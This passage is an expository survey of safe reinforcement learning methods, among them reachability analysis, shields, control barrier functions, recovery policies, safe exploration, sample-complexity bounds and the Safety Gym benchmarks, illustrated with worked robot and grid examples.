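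The word "every" makes this definition demanding. If the agent at the fork in the invented two-route problem slips into the forbidden state on 1% of its long trips, neither route is safe and the fork lies outside $\Omega^*$. The same happens if a model allows wind gusts of any strength, however unlikely, so engineers usually assume a fixed maximum disturbance.

In a small problem with known transitions, a program can find $\Omega^*$ by starting with all permitted states and repeatedly deleting those without a safe action until nothing changes. Suppose the robot moves on a grid, its speed is the number of cells it covers per step, and it can lower its speed by at most 1 before each move. If it is next to the wall at speed 2, it hits the wall even if it brakes, so the first pass deletes that state. If it has two free cells ahead at speed 3, braking leads to the state just deleted, so the second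 pass deletes this state too.

For continuous problems, engineers compute a safety value function. Let $g(s)$ be the margin to the forbidden states, negative inside them. Without disturbances,

$$V(s)=\min\left\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin that the agent will ever have from $s$ onwards if it does its best to avoid the forbidden states, and $\Omega^*$ contains the states where $V$ isn't negative. For the robot, $V=x-v^2/(2b)$, which is −0.5 at 1.5 m and 2 m/s. Control engineers call this Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

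Oh and colleagues note that solving the equation on a grid doesn't work beyond six continuous dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, six dimensions give a trillion cells. The alternative is to train a neural network to approximate $V$. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for a car, using recordings of real extreme driving. Their margin combines the distance to obstacles with a limit on skidding, because a swerve that avoids an obstacle can still spin the car. During training, they use the learned function to penalize the agent and adjust the penalty weight with a PID controller. They don't block actions, so the limit still applies to an average.

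The paper defines a state as unsafe if a single disturbance causes a violation whatever the driver does, and safe if a single sequence of controls prevents a violation under every disturbance. A state can belong to neither set, although the paper treats the two as complements. For example, if gusts from the left and right require steering in opposite directions, the driver can avoid a violation only by knowing in advance which gust will come.

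### Masks and shields

An action mask removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the mask removes the first, the others rise to 60% and 40%. A mask needs a list of the allowed actions in each state, so it suits problems with a limited number of discrete actions. If the agent starts in $\Omega^*$ and the list contains only safe actions in the sense above, the agent never enters a forbidden state during training or afterwards.

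Some systems instead reject a harmful action after the agent has chosen it. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, show why this slows learning. A rejected action earns no reward and leaves the agent in the same state, so its estimated value is the discount factor $\gamma$ times the value of the best action in that state. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the agent rates a rejected action 99% as highly as the best one.

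Seurin and colleagues tested a standard deep Q-learning agent in a maze where only 3 of 15 actions worked in each type of room. The agent reached the exit only 20% of the time because it kept repeating rejected actions. In a text-based game with 46 actions, it succeeded about half the time. They then added a training term that pushes the value of rejected actions below that of valid ones, which reduced rejections and led to near-optimal policies. The rejected actions in these tests were useless rather than dangerous, so the results measure only the effect on learning.

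A shield is a filter derived from a formal rule, such as "never enter the forbidden state" or "after the battery warning, reach the charger within 20 steps". A program combines the rule with a finite model of the environment and solves a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. The resulting shield allows only actions that keep the rule achievable. For a plain ban, this is equivalent to the deletion procedure above. For the battery rule, the shield must also count the steps since the warning. In the version by Alshiekh and colleagues, which Seurin and colleagues summarise, the agent ranks its actions and the simulator executes the highest-ranked one that the shield allows.

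The rule then holds in every episode, provided that the finite model includes everything the real environment can do. Sauer (2025), in *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, notes that engineers can write a shield by hand, derive it from the environment or learn it from experience. Learned shields need less prior knowledge but are less accurate. Sauer also compared shields with constrained optimisation in several environments, including Safety Gymnasium. Which approach was more effective depended on the task, and the choice of training settings had a large effect.

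### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, the filter can replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this using a rule, supplied in advance, that marks each action in each state as allowed or not. It also restricts the value updates to allowed actions. To see why this matters, suppose that reaching the fork gives a reward of −7, and that old data include trips along the short route. An update that considers all actions would give the fork a value of 10, so the agent would go there. With the short route blocked, it would then earn only 6, for a total of −1.

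Cai and colleagues prove that the restricted updates converge if every state has at least one allowed action. A rule that bans only the forbidden states themselves doesn't ensure that every state has one.

A control barrier function $h$ is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. The filter requires that $h$ never fall faster than a rate proportional to its current value. For a robot that can set its velocity $\mathbf{v}$ directly, the condition is

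$$\nabla h\cdot\mathbf{v}\ge-\alpha h.$$

If $h$ is the distance to an obstacle and $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the robot may approach at 3 m/s from 3 m away but only at 0.5 m/s from half a metre. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a formula for the nearest velocity that satisfies the condition:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{safe}}=\mathbf{v}+\frac{\max(0,\,-\alpha h-\nabla h\cdot\mathbf{v})}{\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2}\,\nabla h$$

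If the obstacle is half a metre straight ahead and the policy outputs a velocity of 2 m/s forward and 1 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the forward speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed alone. This takes only a few multiplications, so a program can run it in thousands of simulated environments at once.

The guarantee depends on the model of how the robot moves. The robot with limited brakes can't set its velocity directly. When it is 3 m from the wall and approaching at 3 m/s, it satisfies the condition, but it would have to brake at 3 m/s² to keep satisfying it. It can brake at only 1 m/s², so it hits the wall at about 1.7 m/s. Setting $h=x-v^2/(2b)$ and checking the braking command instead of the velocity fixes this, but the designer has to know the maximum deceleration $b$.

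Safety layers make the same kind of correction, but use a learned cost function instead of a known barrier. According to *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a safety layer approximates the learned cost as a linear function of the action, then solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest acceptable action. Errors in either the learned cost or the linear approximation can therefore cause violations. A similar method avoids the linear approximation by adjusting the action in small steps until the learned cost is acceptable, but it still depends on the accuracy of that cost.

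### Learned critics and recovery policies

When the designer has neither a list of safe actions nor a formula for the barrier, the agent can learn a safety critic and use it to screen actions, as Srinivasan and colleagues' agents did. Many filters add a recovery policy, also called a fallback or backup policy, which is trained only to stay out of forbidden states and takes over when the critic rejects an action.

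Oh and colleagues tested two ways to use these components. A value-based filter executes an action if the learned safety value is acceptable. A rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the recovery policy, and executes the action only if the simulation ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. Suppose the robot approaches the wall at 2 m/s and the filter checks every 0.1 seconds. At 2.3 m from the wall, one more step at full speed would leave 2.1 m, which is enough room to stop, so the filter allows it. At 2.1 m, one more step would leave only 1.9 m, so the recovery policy starts braking.

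In the experiment, a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium had to either reach a goal among pillars or drive in a circle inside walls. Training lasted 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task, with five runs per method. The baselines were CPO and a version of soft actor-critic (SAC) that ended the episode at the first violation. SAC is a standard algorithm with no filter.

| Method | Violations while training the task policy | Return by the end of training |
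|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | none in either task | equal to the best in Goal, highest in Circle |
| Value-based filter | some, but fewer than either baseline | equal to the best in Goal, similar to SAC in Circle |
| SAC, ending episodes at a violation | second-most in Goal, most in Circle | equal to the best in Goal, below the rollout-based filter in Circle |
| CPO | most in Goal, second-most in Circle | much lower in Goal, very little in Circle |

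CPO caught up in the goal task with longer training. In the circle task, the rollout-based filter also learned fastest, probably because high speed near a wall earns a lot of reward, so unfiltered agents crash often. The zero in the table covers only the training of the task policy. The recovery policy and the safety value had to be learned beforehand in a simulator. The filter also simulated the same environment the agent acted in, so its predictions were more accurate than they would be for a real car.

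Oh and colleagues also prove that a perfect filter doesn't reduce the best return a safe policy can achieve. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. It therefore makes any policy safe and doesn't alter policies that are already safe, so the returns achievable with the filter are exactly those that safe policies can achieve. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that every episode starts in $\Omega^*$.

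The benchmark in this theorem is the best policy that never enters a forbidden state. At the fork, that policy earns 6, while a limit of 0.25 visits on average allows a return of 7. An overly strict filter lowers the return further. If a false alarm made it block the long route too, the agent would earn nothing.

### Lyapunov functions

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn a limit on total cost into a condition that the policy can check in each state. The method needs a baseline policy that is already feasible. It uses this policy to construct a Lyapunov function $L(s)$, which sets how much expected cost the agent may still incur from each state onwards. At the start, $L(s_0)\le d$. In every state, the new policy has to satisfy

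$$\mathbb{E}\left[c(s)+L(s')\right]\le L(s).$$

Adding up this inequality over an episode shows that the expected total cost is at most $L(s_0)$, so any policy that satisfies the inequality in every state is feasible. Chow and colleagues also prove that these policies include the best constrained policy if the baseline is close enough to it.

A simple way to construct $L$ is to divide the unused part of the limit equally among the steps. Suppose an episode has ten steps, the baseline never enters the forbidden state, the limit is 0.25 visits, and one step offers a shortcut through the forbidden state. Each step gets an allowance of 0.025, so the agent may take the shortcut only 2.5% of the time, although the limit permits 25%. Repeating the procedure with the new policy as the baseline raises the share to 4.75%, and after 22 rounds it is about 22.5%.

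The guarantee limits the expected cost of each policy, including those used during training, but not the cost of each episode. A limit of zero is the exception, because it holds in every episode if it holds on average. With a limit of zero and the baseline's own expected cost as $L$, the condition works like a filter that allows only states from which the baseline avoids the forbidden state. A baseline that brakes at half strength needs 4 m to stop from 2 m/s, so at that speed the robot has to stay 4 m from the wall instead of the 2 m needed with full braking.

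### Ending the episode

The simplest of these methods ends the episode at the first visit to a forbidden state. It requires only a way to detect the visit and a way to stop the episode. Each episode can then contain at most one visit, but the loss of later rewards discourages that visit without preventing it.

In Oh and colleagues' experiment, SAC relied on this method, and its violations levelled off as training went on, but by then it had accumulated more than any other method in the circle task. A designer who has a safe way to intervene, such as a human driver, can instead end the episode when the agent is about to leave $\Omega^*$. This prevents the visit to a forbidden state, but the designer needs the same knowledge that a filter requires.

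### Carrying the remaining allowance in the state

If the limit allows some cost in each episode, the best action can depend on how much of the limit the agent has already used. Suppose the limit is one visit per episode, and the agent slips into the forbidden state 10% of the time on the way to the fork. It can take the short route if it didn't slip, but has to take the long one if it did, so the average return at the fork is $0.9\times10+0.1\times6=9.6$. If the policy can't depend on whether the agent slipped, it must always take the long route to stay within the limit in every episode, for a return of 6.

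*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining allowance to the state and changes the reward to heavily penalise exceeding the limit. This produces an ordinary MDP, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it. Because the policy takes the allowance as an input, it can adapt to different limits.

With a large enough penalty, the best policy stays within the limit in every episode with probability 1, if any policy can. But the method doesn't block actions, so the agent may exceed the limit while it is learning, and an imperfectly trained policy may exceed it afterwards. The method needs an accurate measurement of past costs but no model of the environment.

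Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, argue that such a strict penalty can be too conservative. In their example, two of three paths earn 8 at a cost of 5, the third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the cost limit is 4. The strict version always takes the third path and earns 3. Their milder version subtracts a finite multiple $\lambda$ of the episode's cost only when that cost exceeds the limit. It earns 4.

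However, they also required the milder policy to take each path at least 10% of the time, and the extra return comes entirely from this requirement. The requirement puts one episode in five over the limit, whereas the strict policy never exceeds it. (They report an expected cost of 3.8, but the costs in the example give $0.2\times5+0.8\times3=3.4$.) If the limit applied only to the average, taking the third path in half the episodes and one of the other two in the rest would earn 5.5 at a cost of exactly 4.

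The milder penalty does have an advantage over an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, which also penalizes the path that stays within the limit. In the example, the agent prefers the third path once $\lambda$ is above 1, whereas an ordinary multiplier would have to be above 2.5.

Jiang and colleagues also give a value of $\lambda$ that guarantees that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of episodes exceeds the limit $d$. To calculate it, they subtract the best return that stays within the limit in every episode from the best return without a limit, then divide by $\varepsilon d$. For 1% of episodes in the example, without the 10% requirement, this gives $(8-3)/(0.01\times4)=125$, although any value above 1 would be enough.

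### Limiting the worst step

State-wise constrained policy optimization (SCPO), the method of Zhao and colleagues, puts the highest cost so far into the state. With $M_t$ for the highest cost before step $t$, each step is charged only the increase,

$$D_t=\max(C_t-M_t,\,0),$$

and the charges add up to the episode's highest cost. The program can therefore use a CPO-style trust region to limit the expected value of that highest cost.

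If the cost is 1 in forbidden states and 0 elsewhere, an episode's highest cost is 1 whenever the agent enters a forbidden state. SCPO therefore limits the probability of entering one at all during an episode, and a limit of 0.25 still allows it in a quarter of episodes. SCPO's guarantee also weakens as episodes get longer, like CPO's. For 1,000 steps, a KL radius of 0.01 and a largest cost advantage of 1, the worst-case error is about 141, although the highest cost can't exceed 1.

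Zhao and colleagues argue that, without prior knowledge of how the environment behaves, no method can guarantee that every step of training respects the limit. SCPO therefore trains the agent to respect the limit on average, without a filter. This is a reasonable choice for training in a simulator, but it doesn't meet a requirement that applies to every episode.

### When the model is wrong or no safe action is left

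A filter that relies on a model can fail without warning when the model is wrong. If the robot's brakes are worn and decelerate it at only 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², the rollout-based filter still starts braking at 2.1 m, but the robot now needs 2.5 m to stop and hits the wall at 0.8 m/s. If the designer assumes the worst braking the robot could have, the filter starts in time, but the robot slows down earlier than necessary when its brakes are good.

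Learned filters can also lose accuracy as training goes on. Once the policy avoids dangerous states, new data rarely include them, and the networks may forget what they had learned about those states. As a remedy, *FAITH* (2026) trains the safety critic, the recovery policy and the filter on stored experience that includes old violations and near misses. The task policy trains on fresh data that pass through the filter, and its reward contains no penalty for danger.

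Sometimes no action passes the filter. Suppose the robot has a wall 0.5 m ahead and a person 0.3 m behind, who is walking towards it at 1 m/s. With $\alpha$ at 1 per second, the barrier for the wall limits the robot's speed to 0.5 m/s, but the barrier for the person requires at least 0.7 m/s, so no speed satisfies both. The same can happen when a disturbance pushes the agent out of $\Omega^*$ or when a learned critic overestimates the risk.

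Some filters draw new actions from the policy until one passes, which Zhao and colleagues call time-consuming. If 1% of actions are acceptable, the filter needs 100 draws on average, and if none are, it never finishes. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead takes a fixed number of steps towards the nearest action that a learned critic accepts, and switches to a learned recovery policy if it finds none. The robot therefore always has an action to take, but the recovery policy may have no safe action either.

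### Adding or removing the filter after training

A policy trained without a filter may keep proposing actions that the filter blocks. Oh and colleagues describe robots that switch back and forth between the policy's action and the filter's correction. If the policy always proposes the short route at the fork, the agent earns 6 when the filter substitutes the long route, but never leaves the fork when the filter substitutes waiting. *Turning Safety into Competence* therefore uses the same filter during and after training, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

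Removing a filter is more dangerous. If a filter replaces the short route with the long one, the agent earns 6 whichever route it proposes, so it has no reason to prefer the long one. It may finish training proposing the short route, and without the filter it would then enter the forbidden state in every episode.

Yang and colleagues measured this effect with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. They trained four policies, one for each combination of with or without a barrier filter and with or without an extra reward term. That term penalised proposed actions that broke the barrier condition or were far from the filter's correction. All four policies also received a penalty for collisions. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal in 1,000 new environments.

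| Training | Success with the filter on | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Once its filter was removed, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than one that had never had a filter, probably because the filter had prevented the collisions from which the other policy learned. The reward term accounts for most of the success when policies run without a filter. Adding a filter during training raised the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, less than the sampling error of about 1.2 points. With random disturbances to the robot's movement, the filter raised it more, from 87.6% to 91.7%. The filter also prevented violations during training.

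*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey and benchmark, covers several ways of learning from corrected actions. The agent can learn as if its proposal had been executed, record the executed action instead, receive a penalty for each correction, or combine the last two. At the fork, a penalty of 1 per correction would lower the value of proposing the short route from 6 to 5, enough for the agent to learn to propose the long route.

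Yang and colleagues wanted to remove the filter because humanoid robots have limited computing power and noisy position estimates. Their real robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 0.3 m high without a filter, while a policy trained without their method stumbled. But in the simulated test, the best policy without a filter failed in 7.3% of environments. A designer who needs the rule to hold in every episode should therefore keep the filter on.

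## Learning without entering forbidden states

The filters in the previous section require prior knowledge, such as a safe set, a braking limit or a critic trained on past accidents. Without it, an agent may have to enter a forbidden state to learn that the state is forbidden or that a certain action leads there. Safe exploration is the study of how to learn without such visits, or with no more than the cost limit allows.

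### What the agent has to know beforehand

Suppose the agent in the invented two-route problem knows only that one of the routes crosses the forbidden state. Whichever route it picks first, it has a 50% chance of entering that state, and no algorithm can do better. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note more generally that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about the unknown environment. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, point out that even a list of the permitted states doesn't tell the agent which actions keep it in those states when the transition probabilities are unknown.

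Several kinds of prior knowledge help, and each can fail.

| Prior knowledge | What the agent can do with it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A safe starting policy | Collect data and earn some reward within the limit | The policy visits only a small part of the environment |
| A bound on how fast danger changes between nearby states | Judge states it hasn't visited from their neighbours | The bound is too low |
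| A model with a known maximum error | Test policies before using them | The real error is larger |
| A warning signal that rises before the forbidden state | Turn back in time | The signal comes too late |

### Working outward from safe ground

An agent can expand the set of states it knows to be safe if it has a bound on how fast danger changes from state to state. Suppose a rover must never stand on ground steeper than 30 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 5 degrees per metre. The rover starts where the slope is 10 degrees, so everything within $(30-10)/5=4$ metres is safe. If the slope actually rises by 2.5 degrees per metre, the rover measures 20 degrees after driving 4 metres, so another 2 metres are safe. It continues this way, stopping at 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 metres. Each move halves the remaining distance to the forbidden ground, which begins 8 metres from the start, so the rover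 never enters it.

The slope reading also serves as a warning. A sensor that reported only 0 for permitted ground and 1 for forbidden ground would read 0 until the agent was already in violation.

The guarantee holds only if the assumed bound on how fast the slope changes is correct. If the slope could change by 10 degrees per metre, the rover might reach forbidden ground after 2 metres of its first 4-metre drive. The rover also has to check that it can get back from each place it adds, or it could roll into a hollow with no safe way out. According to Vignola and colleagues, safe exploration methods have strong guarantees in problems with few states, but they don't scale well to continuous problems.

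### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

When the cost limit is above zero, the agent can take some risks. A common rule is to be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. The agent assumes the highest reward and the highest cost that are consistent with its data, then picks the policy with the most reward that stays within the limit under those assumptions. This leads it to try unfamiliar actions, but only as often as its high cost estimates allow.

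Suppose the fork offers the long route, which the agent knows is safe and earns 6, and a bridge that nobody has tried. The bridge is also safe and earns 9, but the agent doesn't know this. It may enter forbidden states at most 0.25 times per episode on average. It first assumes that every trip over the bridge enters a forbidden state, so it takes the bridge in a quarter of episodes. After $n$ trips without entering a forbidden state, it can be 99% confident that the chance of entering one on a trip is at most $1-0.01^{1/n}$.

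| Trips over the bridge without a visit | Highest plausible chance of a visit | Share of episodes on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 28% |
| 10 | 37% | 68% |
| 17 | 24% | 100% |

The agent needs about 36 episodes on average to complete the 17 trips. If the bridge had earned only 5, the optimism would have disappeared after the first trip, and the agent would have gone back to the long route.

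How fast the agent learns depends on the slack, the gap between the limit and the cost of the safe policy. If the agent entered a forbidden state in 20% of episodes on the long route, it could at first take the bridge in only $(0.25-0.2)/(1-0.2)=6.25\%$ of episodes.

The algorithm in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) also mixes an exploration policy with a known safe baseline. It sets the mixture using pessimistic cost estimates, so that with high probability the policy in every episode satisfies all the constraints. The paper bounds the number of exploration episodes and the number of extra baseline episodes needed to allow them. Safety lowers reward in this approach because those baseline episodes earn less than the best policy would.

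When episodes have many steps, pessimism can rule out every policy, because the agent is unsure about each transition and the worst-case costs can add up to more than the limit. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that this can happen early in exploration, even when the agent has a safe policy. If the constraint applied to single actions, the algorithm could keep one known safe action available at all times. This is harder when the constraint applies to whole policies, so the paper develops a method that doesn't rely on that technique.

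SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), lets the agent switch to the safe policy partway through an episode. Its analysis has to account for the return the agent loses after each switch.

In guarantees of this kind, "safe in every episode" refers only to each policy's expected cost. The agent at the fork may enter a forbidden state on its first trip over a new bridge without violating the guarantee.

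### How many episodes it takes

The sample complexity of a problem is the number of episodes, or of simulator queries, that an algorithm needs to return a nearly optimal policy with high probability. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give bounds for problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, where each step's reward and cost are between 0 and 1. The final policy's return must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of episodes is

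$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ if the cost may exceed the limit by }\varepsilon,\qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ if it may not exceed it at all.}$$

Here $\zeta$, the Slater constant, is the difference between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. The first figure matches the lower bound for problems without constraints, so adding a limit makes learning no harder if small violations are allowed.

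The stricter requirement takes more samples because the algorithm has to aim below the limit, by some margin $\Delta$, to allow for its own errors. Blending the best policy with the safest one, with weight $\Delta/\zeta$ on the safest, gives a policy whose expected cost is at least $\Delta$ below the limit. The blend loses at most $H\Delta/\zeta$ in return, because no policy's return exceeds $H$. To keep this loss to at most $\varepsilon$, the algorithm can choose $\Delta=\varepsilon\zeta/H$, but it then has to estimate costs to within about $\varepsilon\zeta/H$ instead of $\varepsilon$. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, which gives the extra factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$.

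With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon=1$, the first bound is 3.2 million episodes. The bound with no violations allowed is 51 million episodes for a slack of 5 and 1.28 billion for a slack of 1. These are worst-case figures, and a real problem may be much easier. Under a total ban the slack is zero, so the bound with no violations allowed is infinite and gives no guarantee.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári had shown the same pattern in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) for an agent with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. They also proved a matching lower bound for the strict case, so no algorithm can avoid the dependence on $\zeta$ in the worst case. Liu and colleagues show that an agent can match this rate when it has to reach each state by acting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward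 MDPs* (2025) finds the same $1/\zeta^2$ for problems where the long-run average per step matters.

The algorithms usually need to know the slack. Vaswani and colleagues show that an agent can estimate it to within a factor of 2, but the number of extra queries this takes also grows as the slack shrinks. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) addresses problems with several limits, where it is unclear how far all of them can be tightened before no policy meets them.

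None of these sample complexity results guarantees safe exploration. The "zero violation" applies only to the final policy. During training, Liu and colleagues' agent underestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions so that it will try them, and it may exceed the limit.

### Testing policies on sampled models

An agent can avoid much of the risk by making its mistakes in a model built from a simulator or recorded data. The model will be wrong in places, so a policy that is safe in it may not be safe in reality. SBSRL, the method of Vignola and colleagues, therefore checks each policy against many models.

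1. The program starts with an approximate model of how the system moves and a bound on the model's error. It draws a set of random models that fit this knowledge.
2. Before each episode, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted return whose cost stays slightly below the limit in *every* sampled model.
3. The policy also has to pass through enough uncertain states to make the episode informative. If the highest-earning policy already does, this requirement changes nothing.
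4. The agent runs the policy, and the program adjusts the sampled models to fit the new data.
5. When no safe policy is informative enough, exploration ends and the agent uses the best safe policy it has found.

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and exploration ends after a finite number of episodes. The proof assumes that some policy is safe, with a margin, under every model that fits the initial knowledge. It also requires sampling enough models that at least one is close to the real system. If a random model has an independent 1% chance of being close enough in each of four state variables, it has a one in 100 million chance of being close in all four. It would then take about 460 million samples to be 99% sure of drawing at least one such model.

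In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, with 30 samples and five runs each, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and reached near-optimal returns. A version that checked policies only against the average model broke the limit in both tasks. The researchers compared three ways of drawing the samples. Two produced no violations, and the third went over the cart-pole limit of 1.5 by about 0.006 on average in its worst episode. The proof doesn't cover the sampling method used in the main experiments, so these results support the general idea rather than the theorem.

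Another experiment tested SBSRL, with five neural networks as the sampled models, on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres. A safe but mediocre policy first drove the real car for 25,000 steps to collect data. The car then learned for 75 episodes, in three runs. The cost was the energy lost in collisions, with a limit that allowed light contact with the tyres. SBSRL improved on the starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout, while a version that used only the average cost prediction had higher costs.

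In five simulated tasks, some with a humanoid or four-legged robot, SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout learning in 25 runs per task. It also earned more reward than the safe methods it was compared with, including SOOPER. But the agents started from data that a different, possibly unsafe policy had collected, and the results don't count any accidents during that collection.

### Unfamiliar tasks

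Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent can remain cautious in tasks it hasn't seen. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on records of a teacher exploring and solving many tasks, then froze its parameters. In a new task, the agent adapts only through in-context learning, by reading the growing record of its own actions, rewards and costs.

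The test tasks differed from the training tasks in ways the agent couldn't observe directly. In two navigation tasks, PointGoal and CarGoal, it couldn't sense goals or hazards until it reached them, and they had moved from the centre of the map towards the edges. In two running tasks, it incurred a cost for exceeding a hidden speed limit that it hadn't encountered in training. The fifth task was a grid with a hidden goal and obstacles.

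Kwon and colleagues compared the plain transformer, Safe AD, with A-Lag, a version that makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. The strength of this correction starts at zero and changes after each episode, like the adjustable penalty weight in Lagrangian training. A third method, CDT, is a transformer trained on recorded data to aim for a given return and cost. The table shows how often each method exceeded the limit in four of the tasks, averaged over three training runs.

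| Task | Safe AD | A-Lag | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 13.9% | 13.7% | 19.5% |
| CarGoal | 20.7% | 16.4% | 27.0% |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 12.3% | 15.8% | 23.9% |
| Ant (running) | 35.6% | 18.4% | 36.4% |

A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five tasks, but its final return was lower in four of them, by 18% in Ant and by 5% to 7% in the other three. In Ant, A-Lag exceeded the cost limit about half as often as Safe AD, but by about 12 each time instead of 6, so the average excess was the same. The PointGoal results are of little use for comparing the methods, because none of them reached the goal in more than 35% of the final episodes.

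With A-Lag, violations dropped after the first episode in every task. This is some evidence that the agent adapts, but it also means the agent learned about the hidden hazards and limits partly by running into them. The extra term can't prevent this, because it predicts only the cost of the next step and takes effect only after an episode has gone over the limit.

### When caution stops learning

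An agent that takes no risks can't learn that an action it considers risky is safe. If the limit at the fork with the untried bridge is zero, the agent always has to assume the worst about the bridge, so it loses 3 in every episode even though the bridge is safe. With a limit of 0.25, it loses only about 56 in total before it takes the bridge every time.

The rover can get stuck in a similar way. If a ridge of 35-degree ground surrounds it, the certified area stops growing at the ridge, even if the best route to the goal lies beyond it and the ridge has a safe pass that the rover could find only from the far side.

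The optimality guarantee for SBSRL likewise covers only policies that the agent can reach from its safe start through a continuous series of safe policies. For example, a vehicle trying to cross a ditch might stop at the edge at low speed, fall in at medium speed, and clear the ditch at high speed. An agent that raises its speed a little at a time cannot reach the high speeds without passing through the unsafe medium ones. Vignola and colleagues note that the size of the safety margin affects which policies are connected, so a larger margin can cut the agent off from policies it could otherwise have reached.

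If the limit is above zero and applies to an average, the agent can get past the ditch by randomising. It can jump at full speed in a few episodes and drive slowly in the rest, with jumps rare enough that the average cost would stay within the limit even if every jump failed. This isn't possible under a total ban, or when the limit has to hold in every episode.

Rules that block actions can also keep an agent from learning the best policy. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, notes that standard convergence proofs for learning action-values require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. In a 4×4 grid, a rule against two consecutive moves to the right still meets this requirement, because the agent can reach the same cell by a different path and move right from there. A rule that allows a move to the right only after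 two consecutive moves up violates the requirement, because the agent can never move right in the two lower rows and so may miss the best route. Chen gives a test that designers can use to check in advance whether a rule preserves the best policy, but it requires a known environment without randomness.

Experiments also suggest that the amount of exploration needs tuning. In the pendulum task, SBSRL learned faster than a method that spent its first three or five episodes exploring without regard to reward. But when Vignola and colleagues required too much information from each episode, no safe policy could provide it. The program soon dropped the requirement, and the agent then behaved almost as if there had never been one.

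## Measuring violations and lost performance

Researchers who call an agent safe usually mean that its average cost in a simulator at the end of training was at or below a limit they chose. How meaningful this result is depends on the tasks, the limit, the number of test episodes, and how much reward the agent gave up. Many of the published numbers come from two related benchmarks.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

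Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym in 2019 because researchers were testing their methods on different tasks and in different ways. It has three simulated robots: a point that turns and drives, a two-wheeled car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. The robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box to a target while avoiding hazard circles on the ground, fragile vases, rigid pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task has one level with nothing to avoid and two harder levels with constraints, for a total of 9 unconstrained and 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the agent can't memorise a route.

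The cost is 1 for each step with any unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues limited the average total cost per episode to 25, or 2.5% of steps. They left the limit out of the benchmark itself because they thought the designer should choose it, but 25 became customary. This limit doesn't ban forbidden states, since an agent can meet it while standing in a hazard for 25 steps in every episode. At that rate, a training run of 10 million steps includes 250,000 unsafe steps.

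The same cost limit is also much stricter in some tasks than in others. In OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* benchmark results, an agent trained with ordinary PPO has an average cost of 56 in PointGoal, where a point robot drives to goals among hazards, and 958 in a task where Ant, a four-legged robot, should keep below a speed limit. Meeting a cost limit of 25 therefore means cutting the average cost by 55% in the first task and 97% in the second.

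*Safety-Gymnasium*, the 2023 successor to Safety Gym, runs on newer physics software. It adds two robots, a racing car and an ant, along with walking and running under a speed limit, tasks with only camera input, and tasks for several agents. In one group of tasks, two robot hands throw and catch a ball while keeping a finger joint within 10 degrees of center, though the joint can bend 20 degrees either way.

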